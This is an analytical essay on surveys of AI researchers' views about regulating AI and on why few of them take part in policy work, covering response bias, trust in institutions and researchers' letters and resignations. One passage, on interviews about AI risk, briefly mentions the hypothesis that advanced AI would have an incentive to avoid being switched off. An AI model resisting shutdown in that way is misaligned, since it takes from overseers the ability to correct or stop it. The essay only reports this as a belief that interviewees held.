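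In July and August 2023, the polling company Generation Lab asked 213 computer science professors at leading American universities who should regulate AI. According to Axios' *Exclusive survey* (2023), 37% chose a new federal agency, 22% a global organisation or treaty, 16% Congress, 4% the White House and 3% the private sector. About one in six thought AI either should not or could not be regulated.

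People who think AI regulation is impossible do not necessarily oppose it. Loughlin (2023), in *Experts Say Federal Agency or Global Organization Should Govern AI*, reports that 14% thought regulation was impossible and only 3%, about six professors, thought it was wrong. Counting the whole one in six as opponents would make opposition look almost six times as common as it was.

The professors agreed much less about how to regulate. Generation Lab offered them options such as liability frameworks, which determine who pays for harm, and "human-in-the-loop" requirements, which keep a person involved in a machine's decisions. No more than 16% chose any one option. People who favour regulation can therefore oppose a particular bill. When California considered SB 1047 in 2024, Geoffrey Hinton supported it, but the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who said she was not against AI governance,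 argued that it would hurt universities and open-source projects.

Bao (2022), in *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 2,199 survey replies from March and April 2022 by people at American institutions who had published on AI. On average, respondents rated the statement "Existing regulations for AI applications are sufficient" 2.2 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some of those who disagreed may have wanted different rules rather than more, but the United States had so few rules specific to AI at the time that most probably wanted more. About half of the respondents worked in computer science, and many of the others were engineers, doctors or biologists.

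O'Donovan and colleagues' summer 2024 survey received 4,260 usable replies from around the world. Two-thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects. Almost all agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups, and women agreed more strongly than men. Agreeing with either statement does not necessarily mean supporting regulation. "Responsible" could mean legally liable or merely blameworthy, and someone who would prefer no AI regulator could still want any existing one to consider all groups.

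Only 4.0% of the answers about respondents' greatest worry concerned regulation, whether too little, too much or badly made, so very few people worried most about excessive regulation. But this does not measure how many oppose regulation, because a researcher may dislike it and still worry more about unemployment.

More recent publications do not show researchers turning against governance, though they cover it less. Pew Research Center found in 2024 that similar shares of AI experts and the American public wanted more control and regulation. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which 77% thought it more important to design systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits than to pursue AGI directly. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated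 future* (Petrova, 2026) describes a survey in which technical experts were more optimistic about AI than the public.

Researchers can be optimistic about AI and still support rules for it. Of those who answered O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits at least balanced its risks, and many of the same people wanted limits on what AI companies may do.

### Rules that would affect researchers' own field

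Rules that bind other people are easy to support, so researchers' views on limits to their own work are a better test of whether they oppose governance. Zhang and colleagues asked about several such limits in September and October 2019. They invited 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the questionnaire.

One question was about "pre-publication review", a policy under which universities, companies and other institutions would seriously discuss the ethics of publishing research that might do harm. Of the respondents, 59% agreed that institutions should do this (20% strongly and 39% somewhat). The idea was topical because OpenAI had announced a text generator called GPT-2 that February but held back the full version for months for fear of misuse.

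A review of this kind could delay or stop a paper, so support for it means more than support for regulation in the abstract. But research institutions would be imposing this rule on themselves, and the 59% who support it might well object if a government agency did the reviewing.

The other 41% were not necessarily against the idea, since they include people who were neutral or unsure. In the same survey, Zhang and colleagues asked about Google's 2018 decision to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Support for that decision was also 59%, but only 9% opposed it.

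About 84% of respondents thought researchers must always publish a general description of their methods, but only 22% thought they must always release the trained model. Most therefore thought researchers could sometimes withhold the model, which is the part other people could most easily misuse, although some may have been thinking of commercial secrets rather than misuse.

A more widely quoted result is that 68% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. This is weaker evidence about governance, because the question did not mention laws or institutions. Zhang and colleagues also defined safety broadly enough to include making systems "more robust" and "more trustworthy", which most engineers want anyway. The figure was 47% in a similar 2016 survey, but that survey used a different definition of safety, which may explain some of the increase.

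In the 2024 survey, only one in four respondents thought AI companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. More than 65% wanted some restriction, such as a right for creators to opt out. 47% of academics and 43% of researchers in industry chose the strictest option, which would require companies to get the creator's explicit permission. Academics may have seen this as a rule for other people, but researchers in industry, who chose it nearly as often, could hardly have seen it that way.

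### What researchers said they would do about autonomous weapons

Zhang and colleagues asked respondents about lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed other researchers working on these weapons. The team then asked everyone who strongly or somewhat opposed this work what they would do if their own organisation decided to build such weapons.

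Three-quarters of these opponents said they would avoid the project themselves, and fewer than 1% said they would do nothing. Of all respondents, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign, and 25% said they would speak out publicly, in the media or online. Speaking out is a form of engagement with governance, but resigning may not be, since a researcher can resign without telling anybody why.

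The respondents did not oppose all military work. Only 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics software. One would expect this pattern from people who want rules about particular uses of AI.

Saying one would resign is easier than resigning, so probably far fewer than 31% would do it. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven in 2018, but only about a dozen resigned over it, according to press reports at the time. The comparison is imperfect, because Maven was not an autonomous weapon and most people at Google do not do machine-learning research. Google also let the contract lapse, so most of the protesters got what they wanted without resigning.

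### Whom researchers want to make the rules

Researchers' support for governance depends on who would be in charge. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how much they would trust various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). Non-governmental scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored above 2. The European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74.

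National governments scored relatively low and militaries lower still. Respondents who did their research in the United States gave the American military 0.73. In a 2018 survey, the American public gave it 1.56 and the United Nations only 1.06. American politicians who follow public opinion may therefore assign AI policy to institutions that researchers distrust, while the scientific associations that researchers trust most cannot pass laws.

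Bao asked respondents which of 13 groups should have a say if the United States made new rules for AI, and let them choose as many as they liked. Bao also used a statistical method to sort people with similar answers into five classes. The last column of the table shows the 17% of respondents in the class least willing to include any of the groups.

| Group that should have a say | All respondents | Least inclusive class |
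|---|---|---|
| University scientists | 91% | 73% |
| Regulatory agencies | 79% | 48% |
| Citizens, for example through public forums | 76% | 36% |
| Industry scientists | 75% | 50% |
| AI-related non-profits | 72% | 35% |
| End users | 68% | 31% |
| Digital rights groups | 67% | 19% |
| Congress | 61% | 19% |
| Intergovernmental bodies | 57% | 14% |
| The courts | 52% | 19% |
| Law enforcement agencies | 49% | 17% |
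| Large technology companies | 47% | 18% |
| The White House | 43% | 5% |

Researchers seem to regard regulation as at least partly their profession's business, since 91% wanted university scientists to take part. Even in the least inclusive class, almost three-quarters did. But respondents were choosing a group, and many may have expected others in it to do the work.

Opponents of regulation are most likely to be in the least inclusive class, because its members were also more inclined than those of the most inclusive class to call existing rules sufficient. But they may have had no strong opinion about who should be involved, and Bao calls them "input agnostic". Another 21% of respondents favoured scientists and industry over government, and only 27% of them wanted Congress to have a say, compared with 99% of the most inclusive class.

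Large technology companies came second from last, and other evidence suggests that many academics distrust what these companies say about regulation. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress to license the most powerful AI models. In Generation Lab's *AI Expert Survey* of 216 computer science professors that October, 56% called AI companies' leaders somewhat or extremely "disingenuous" in their calls for regulation, according to Axios' *Expert survey* (2023). Professors who suspect a proposal is meant to protect large companies from competition may refuse to support it, and an observer could easily mistake this for opposition to regulation in general.

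Bao also asked whether AI scientists would accept advice from social scientists. On a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), respondents rated their own likelihood of using insights from social science at 3.7 on average, and that of most AI scientists at 3.1. If the sample was typical of AI scientists, the two averages should be about equal. Respondents who specialise in ethics account for part of the gap, and people's tendency to describe themselves favourably in surveys may also contribute. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reporting on the 2024 survey, found that researchers ignore social science even though they hope AI will embody human values.

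People who often read about AI's effects on society were more likely to want all 13 groups involved. Reading may have led them to this view, or people who already held it may read more about the subject. Bao showed some respondents a short article urging AI scientists to work with social scientists, but it made no significant difference to what they said about their own plans.

### The people who did not answer

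Five out of six people whom Zhang and colleagues invited did not respond. The effect on the results depends on what those people think. Let r be the response rate, p the share of respondents who support a policy, and s the share of non-respondents who support it. True support is then

rp + (1 − r)s.

Of the researchers surveyed about pre-publication review, 17% responded, and 59% of those respondents supported it. True support could be anywhere from about 10%, if no non-respondent supported the policy, to about 93%, if they all did.

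Both extremes are very unlikely, because all of the roughly 2,500 non-respondents would have to share one opinion. Most of them presumably missed the e-mail or were busy, which has little to do with their views on publishing. Zhang and colleagues compared respondents with non-respondents and found them fairly similar: 91% of respondents and 89% of non-respondents were men. Respondents were somewhat more likely to work at universities and had a lower h-index, a measure based on how often other scientists cite a person's papers. These comparisons are reassuring, but they don't cover people's opinions.

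A much smaller difference between respondents and non-respondents would change the conclusion. Support for pre-publication review is 59% among respondents, but true support is below half if support among non-respondents is below about 48%, only 11 points lower. It is therefore uncertain whether most researchers support pre-publication review. The result on AI safety is more robust, since support among non-respondents would have to be below 46%, or 22 points lower than among respondents, for true support to fall below half.

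A larger sample does not solve this problem. O'Donovan and colleagues sent 99,516 invitations and received 7,595 started questionnaires (7.6%), 5,318 completed ones (5.3%) and 4,260 usable replies (4.3%). Two-thirds of the usable respondents wanted to hold the makers of AI systems responsible. By the same arithmetic, the true figure among everyone invited could be anywhere from 3% to 99%. This range is wider than the 2019 survey's, even though that survey had only an eighth as many respondents.

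The bias probably makes support look higher than it is. Researchers who find governance dull are the most likely to ignore a questionnaire about it. The 2019 survey also overrepresented academics, and researchers at companies may have more to lose from regulation. In the 2024 survey, researchers at companies were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

Some of the bias instead makes surveys understate how important researchers consider AI governance. Grace reports that women were about two-thirds as likely as the average invitee to answer the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and in the 2019 survey men tended to rate AI governance problems as less important than other respondents did. But this effect is small because women are about a tenth of the researchers invited.

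People who don't answer these surveys are more likely to be indifferent than hostile, since someone who strongly opposes regulation has a reason to reply and say so. There are exceptions. In 2024 Grace's team gave people who declined its survey a link to explain why. Only 12 out of tens of thousands did so, and two of them wanted to prevent harm that they expected such research to cause. Widespread indifference would still matter for governance, because very few researchers may be willing to spend an afternoon on a policy even if few oppose it.

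The surveys agree, but they would all overstate support in the same way if uninterested researchers ignored every questionnaire about AI and society.

### Whether to ask researchers for predictions

O'Donovan and colleagues have a different complaint, that most earlier surveys asked researchers to predict the future. They mainly criticize the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, who asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% in most versions of the question and 10% in one.

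O'Donovan and colleagues argue that this treats AI researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, when they are experts only in building AI. Asking for a probability also hides how uncertain people are, and it gives those who think about risk in other terms no way to express their views. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers an open question about their greatest worry, only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk, meaning a catastrophe such as human extinction.

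Some critics also suspect the motives behind the prediction survey. Scientific American reported that AI Impacts had received money from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement known for its concern about catastrophic AI. Some researchers thought this funding and the framing of the questions had biased the results towards alarm.

Grace had answered most of these points in October 2025, some months before O'Donovan and colleagues' paper appeared. She thinks even rough guesses are informative, because they refute a common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. She also says that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone. Much of the money, she says, is used to pay respondents so that a broader range of people take part.

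She also offers evidence that the questions did not simply attract worried respondents or make respondents worried. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation, before extinction came up. Those who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same median answer, 5%, as everyone else. She concedes that it is unclear how many respondents were picturing literal extinction and how many were picturing a lesser disaster.

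Grace in turn criticises the 2024 survey, contrasting its 4% response rate with her own 15%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because her figure includes everyone who answered anything, while the 4% includes only usable replies. If we count only people who reached the end, her rate was 14% and the 2024 survey's was 5.3%, which is still a large difference. She also objects that the analysis omits about 20% of the completed questionnaires. They were probably left out because the respondents had not ticked "yes" on the consent form.

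The two sets of results are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which she considers almost certain. Prediction surveys have a more serious limitation for studying attitudes to governance, which is that they do not measure whether a person supports a law. Someone who expects a catastrophe may think regulation is useless against it, and someone who finds the idea absurd may still want strict rules on privacy. Most respondents in 2024 wanted limits on training data and very few named extinction as their main worry, so support for governance does not depend on fearing extinction.

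O'Donovan and colleagues suspect that the public debate, dominated by a few powerful voices and extreme claims, pushes aside what ordinary researchers know. If they are right, some researchers may stay out of policy because the debate rarely concerns the problems they want to solve. These surveys included no question about that reason.

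## Whether the stated reasons explain what researchers do

A researcher who tells an interviewer that politicians do not understand AI may have stayed out of policy for that reason. She may instead have stayed out because she was worried about getting tenure, and blamed politicians' ignorance because it seemed a more respectable answer. Or she may never have considered taking part until the interviewer brought it up, and thought of a reason on the spot. An analyst would give all three answers the same tag, although the stated reason is the cause only in the first case.

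### What would happen without the reason

Removing a stated reason should help show whether it was the real one. Suppose a researcher says he knows too little about policy to help, and his university offers a short course on how governments make laws. If lack of knowledge was the cause, he should start answering government consultations after the course. If the real cause was lack of time, he will skip the course, or take it and then give another reason, and only a lighter teaching load would make a difference. If he thought of the reason only when asked, the course will probably do little, but a personal invitation from an official might be enough, since nothing in particular was holding him back. He might also give a different reason if asked again a month later.

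A draft law restricting the datasets a theorist uses would test the relevance objection in the same way, and a sudden advance in AI would test the timing objection. Someone who stayed out because advanced AI seemed a century away should become more interested when forecasts fall to 20 years. Someone who was making an excuse might instead say that AI now moves too fast for any law to keep up.

A reason may be sincere even if removing it changes nothing, because people can have several reasons at once. Suppose 100 researchers stay out of policy: 60 lack both time and confidence, 20 lack only confidence and 20 lack only time. A training course that gave confidence to everyone who lacked it would bring in only 20 of them, even though lack of confidence was holding back 80.

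### The follow-up to the 2022 interviews

No published experiment seems to have removed one of these reasons and then counted how many machine-learning researchers took part in policy. Gates's interviews, in which researchers heard arguments for taking the dangers of advanced AI seriously, are a rough substitute. On 29 July 2022, five to six months after the conversations, Gates e-mailed the 86 people in the university study to ask what had changed. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take new actions in their work.

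Changed beliefs were more than three times as common as changed behaviour. One would expect this if beliefs are only part of what holds people back. But it was easier to answer yes to the question about beliefs, since remembering an argument might count as a lasting effect. The new actions may also have been unrelated to policy, and could have been as small as reading a paper.

The 13 people who were potentially interested in alignment research had sounded the most willing. Eleven of them answered the follow-up, and none reported a new action. Eleven people are too few to show that their interest was mere politeness. By the Wilson method, none out of 11 is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%.

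The researchers' inaction also has a less cynical explanation, consistent with what they had said. Almost all of the 13 had said they would need to learn more about the problem, or need a more specific research question or some incentive, and a conversation of an hour or less gave them little of this.

Accepting Gates's arguments did not clearly lead to action either. Among people who accepted that advanced AI would fail to pursue exactly the goals its designers intended, 19% reported new actions, slightly more than the average. Among those who accepted that it would have an incentive to avoid being switched off, only 11% did. If belief in the danger strongly affected behaviour, both figures should be above average. But only 12 people in total reported new actions, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

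### What holds back other scientists

Researchers who study climate activism have measured willingness to act separately from action. The University of Amsterdam's *Scientists and climate change extreme concern and high level of engagement* (2024) describes a survey, led by Fabian Dablander and colleagues, of more than 9,000 scientists from all disciplines. They propose that scientists first become willing to act by overcoming mostly intellectual barriers, such as doubting that action works, knowing too little or fearing for their credibility. In their model, willing scientists must then overcome mostly practical barriers, such as a lack of time, skills or opportunities, before they act.

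Many scientists appear willing to act but have not done so. According to *How scientists can contribute to the social movements essential to protecting climate*, 58% were willing to engage in climate advocacy, but only 29% had. For civil disobedience, the figures were 45% and 10%.

The three objections to AI policy mostly concern the first step. If the climate model also fits AI, answering all three might make many more researchers willing to engage without getting many more to do so. The model is only a proposal, however, because a single survey cannot show that people go through the steps in that order.

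Relevance does seem to matter. *Actions speak louder than words*, a review of scientific activism, reports that climate researchers took part in twice as many civic actions on average as other scientists in the same survey. Some climate researchers may have chosen their field because they already cared about the subject.

Ecologists have studied policy work more directly. *A more social science* (Singh, Tam and colleagues, 2014) surveyed people at several ecology conferences about five kinds of activity, from reporting results to acting as a decision-maker. Respondents who felt competent at policy work were more active in all five, and bad past experiences discouraged people from taking part. An early analysis of about 500 questionnaires also linked activity to having tenure and to how much time respondents thought they had.

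This supports one half of the expertise objection, that researchers stay away from policy work because they feel they know too little. But doing policy work could also be what makes researchers confident, since people get better at it with practice. Singh recommended training early in a scientist's career, which would help only if confidence leads researchers to do policy work.

Northern Arizona University's *Scientists eager to engage on environment but still hesitate, research shows* reports that 98% of the ecologists said they would advocate a policy if they felt there was enough scientific evidence for it. Each respondent could decide how much evidence was enough, so agreeing committed them to very little. Their actual participation was fairly low.

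Singh, Farjalla and colleagues later looked more closely at rewards in *Researcher engagement in policy deemed societally beneficial yet unrewarded* (2019), which surveyed 634 established researchers and 458 students in 55 countries. They recruited partly through ecologists' mailing lists and asked recipients to pass the survey on, so people who care about engagement are probably over-represented.

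Respondents rated how much research, teaching, committee work and engagement benefit society, and how well their institutions reward each. They rated engagement as more beneficial than research. Yet a strong majority said institutions highly reward research, while the most common answer for engagement was "slightly rewarded". Even so, 81% of the 315 institutions mentioned engagement or something similar in their mission statements or strategies. Of the respondents who neither took positions on policy nor acted as decision-makers, 52% said their institution would not reward them for doing so.

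The 52% figure shows that many inactive people saw no reward, but not that this kept them inactive. Comparing people by whether they expected rewards is more informative. Established researchers who did were more active in three of the five kinds of engagement, including bringing science into policy decisions. There was no such difference among students.

Respondents' stated motives were a poor guide to what they did. Most said they engaged for unselfish reasons, such as contributing to a better world, but only one of the six unselfish motives, the wish to combat poor or ideological policymaking, was associated with more activity. Those who felt it most were more likely to take a public position. In this survey, a low opinion of policy was therefore associated with engagement, although AI researchers' complaints about policymakers' ignorance are usually presented as a reason to stay away.

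Lack of time is the most common complaint when researchers choose from a list. *Benefits of public engagement in research and barriers to participation*, a UK-based survey, found that 81.2% of respondents named competing demands on their time, 77.6% limited funding or resources, and 58.8% a lack of institutional support or recognition. Giving respondents a fixed list tends to inflate such figures, and the survey covered public engagement in general, not only policy.

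None of the twelve tags for the 28 policy answers in Gates's interviews concerns time, promotion, bad experiences or the opinion of colleagues. AI researchers may still face these barriers, because Gates asked what people thought about policy, and someone answering that question has no particular reason to mention a teaching load. The large surveys of AI researchers described above also did not offer these barriers as answers to a question about policy.

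Objections on principle are also missing from the answers. Some of the 47 climate scientists interviewed for *Advocacy* worried that taking sides would bias their science or abuse their authority as experts, though others thought that scientists have a duty to speak out. An AI researcher who shared that worry might decline to support a bill even if she had time, and it would be unfair to call her reason an excuse.

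### Misjudged colleagues

Many of the ecologists feared that their peers would disapprove of advocacy. If most people in a field privately approve of something but believe that the others do not, they may all keep quiet, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Telling them how many of their peers approve could then change what they do without changing anyone's opinion of the policy.

Gates asked some interviewees what they would change about their colleagues' beliefs about AI. Of the 41 with a recorded answer, 18 (44%) wanted colleagues to care more about ethics or safety. Thirteen wanted colleagues to have better opinions about advanced AI, and 13 said that AI was overhyped. Ten wanted no change.

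Those 18 people presumably thought their colleagues cared too little. They may have been right, since the other 23 of the 41 did not express the same wish. To show that the 18 had misjudged their colleagues, Gates would have needed to ask them how many colleagues they thought cared and compare their guesses with the real number.

*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) makes a comparison of this kind, using a survey of 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States who were looking for work. Respondents said how concerned they would be if a company used their labour in various ways, and how concerned they thought their field was. The results below come from the 90 who were in their fourth year or had recently graduated.

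| Use of the respondent's labour | Level of concern | Own view | View attributed to the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military purposes | Concern or strong concern | 30% | 17% |
| By a company that harms the environment | No concern | 21% | 37% |
| By a company that invades privacy | Strong concern | 22% | 1% |
| By a company that harms mental health | No concern | 26% | 43% |
| By a company that harms mental health | Strong concern | 23% | 6% |

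All of these gaps were statistically significant. The gap for exploitative working conditions was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. Abdalla and colleagues conclude that students overestimate their peers' apathy.

The gaps probably exaggerate how much respondents underestimate the field's concern. Respondents appear to have chosen one level of concern to represent the whole field, and few people would choose an extreme level to do that. Even if everybody knew that 22% of students were strongly concerned about privacy, almost nobody would describe the typical student as strongly concerned. The respondents also volunteered without payment, so they may care more than other students, in which case their low estimate of the field's concern could be partly correct.

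*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) used a better measure. The survey, run in May and June 2022, asked language-technology researchers whether they agreed with various statements, and then what percentage of their peers they thought would agree. The analysis included 327 people, about 5% of those who had recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues.

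In this survey, 41% of respondents who took a side agreed that governments should regulate the development and deployment of language systems, unlike the majorities for regulation described above. The statement covered development as well as use, and several respondents said their answer depended on the details. The survey also came before ChatGPT.

On average, the researchers accurately predicted their peers' support for regulation, but 31% guessed that no more than a fifth would agree. A supporter who made that guess would think she had at most half as many allies as she really had. Predictions were less accurate on some other subjects. For example, 82% wanted the field to draw more on disciplines such as cognitive science, while the average prediction was 53%.

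Similar mistakes occur outside computing. When the academic publisher Sage surveyed more than 1,800 social and behavioural scientists, 92% agreed that the ultimate goal of research is to benefit society, but only 76% believed that their peers shared this view (FABBS, *Scientists Are Committed to Impactful Research, According to Sage Survey*, 2026). People like to think well of themselves, which may account for some of the gap.

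### Careers, employers and funders

The students in the 2026 study had strong financial reasons not to act on their concerns. They ranked pay first and ethical concerns last among six considerations in choosing a job. Of those who had applied to a company connected with a practice that concerned them, only 55% said that knowing about the connection made them less likely to apply. Some hoped for legislation or said that someone else was responsible.

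A student who helped with Abdalla and colleagues' study asked not to be named because they thought working on such a political subject could damage their career. This is one person, but someone with that fear would also have reason to give an interviewer a safer explanation for avoiding policy.

Experienced AI researchers have had more bargaining power. Belfield argues in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) that companies had to listen to them because they were scarce and expensive to replace. In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. Belfield also thought a growing supply of AI graduates could weaken this bargaining power. The students' fear of unemployment in 2026 suggests that new graduates, at least, now have little of it.

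Companies can also restrict what their employees say. Belfield points to non-disclosure agreements, which can prevent people from raising concerns publicly even after they leave. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a right to warn the public about risks from AI. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

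More recently, three safety researchers fired by OpenAI disputed their dismissals in an open letter, saying the firings may have a "chilling" effect on other employees (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). This is their side of the dispute, but colleagues who believe it may keep quiet whether or not OpenAI had good grounds.

Evidence about funders is much weaker. In the survey by Michael and colleagues, 74% of respondents thought private firms had too much influence on the direction of the field (82% of academics and 58% of researchers in industry). This finding concerns what people choose to study and does not show that academics with company funding are less willing to advise governments, though they may well be.

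### What researchers have done

Some researchers have taken part in policy despite these pressures. In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the Pentagon's Project Maven, roughly 3.5% of the 85,000 people who worked for Google's parent company at the time. The share among its machine-learning researchers may have been very different.

Estimating the share of the whole field is harder because estimates of its size vary widely. Belfield cites one estimate of 22,400 to 36,500 people and another of 300,000. The table uses the lowest and highest of these figures.

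| Action | People involved | Share of the field |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons | 4,500 AI and robotics researchers | 1.5% to 20% |
| 2018 boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over a suspected weapons project | 50 | 0.02% to 0.2% |
| European Commission's expert group on AI | 52, including people from companies and civil society | At most 0.2% |

These shares are rough because the letter collected signatures over several years, and some of the roboticists who signed may not belong to the field as either estimate defines it. But these errors are too small to explain the difference between how many researchers signed a letter and how many did something more demanding. At Google, too, far more people signed the letter than resigned.

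The demands on researchers' time and the harm to their careers could explain this pattern, but so could a lack of opportunity. The European Commission chose its 52 experts, and parliamentary committees choose their witnesses. Researchers who are not invited cannot testify even if they are willing, so the small number of witnesses does not show that researchers are reluctant.

The protest over Project Maven also avoided the objections about expertise and relevance. Google's employees were writing to their own chief executive, so they did not have to trust politicians or understand how Congress works. They also could not easily say that the subject had nothing to do with their company's work. People who would ignore a government consultation might therefore sign such a letter, which suggests that for some of them these objections are more than excuses. But signing took only a few minutes, so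 a lack of time could explain the difference equally well.

AI company employees have since addressed governments directly. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies publicly supported SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed. In October 2025, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, were among the first to sign a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe. Most of the tens of thousands of people who added their names were members of the public, so the total is weak evidence of what researchers think.

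In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help slow the industry down, according to Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026). ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories included senior staff at the largest companies, who wanted safety and security measures to catch up. The letter followed a serious security incident at OpenAI.

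This is close to the test that a sudden advance in AI would provide. If researchers had stayed out of policy because danger seemed remote, we would expect some of them to act once it no longer did. But the signatories may never have held that view, and the people who did may still be silent. The incident also happened in the signatories' own industry, so it made the subject more relevant to them as well as more urgent.
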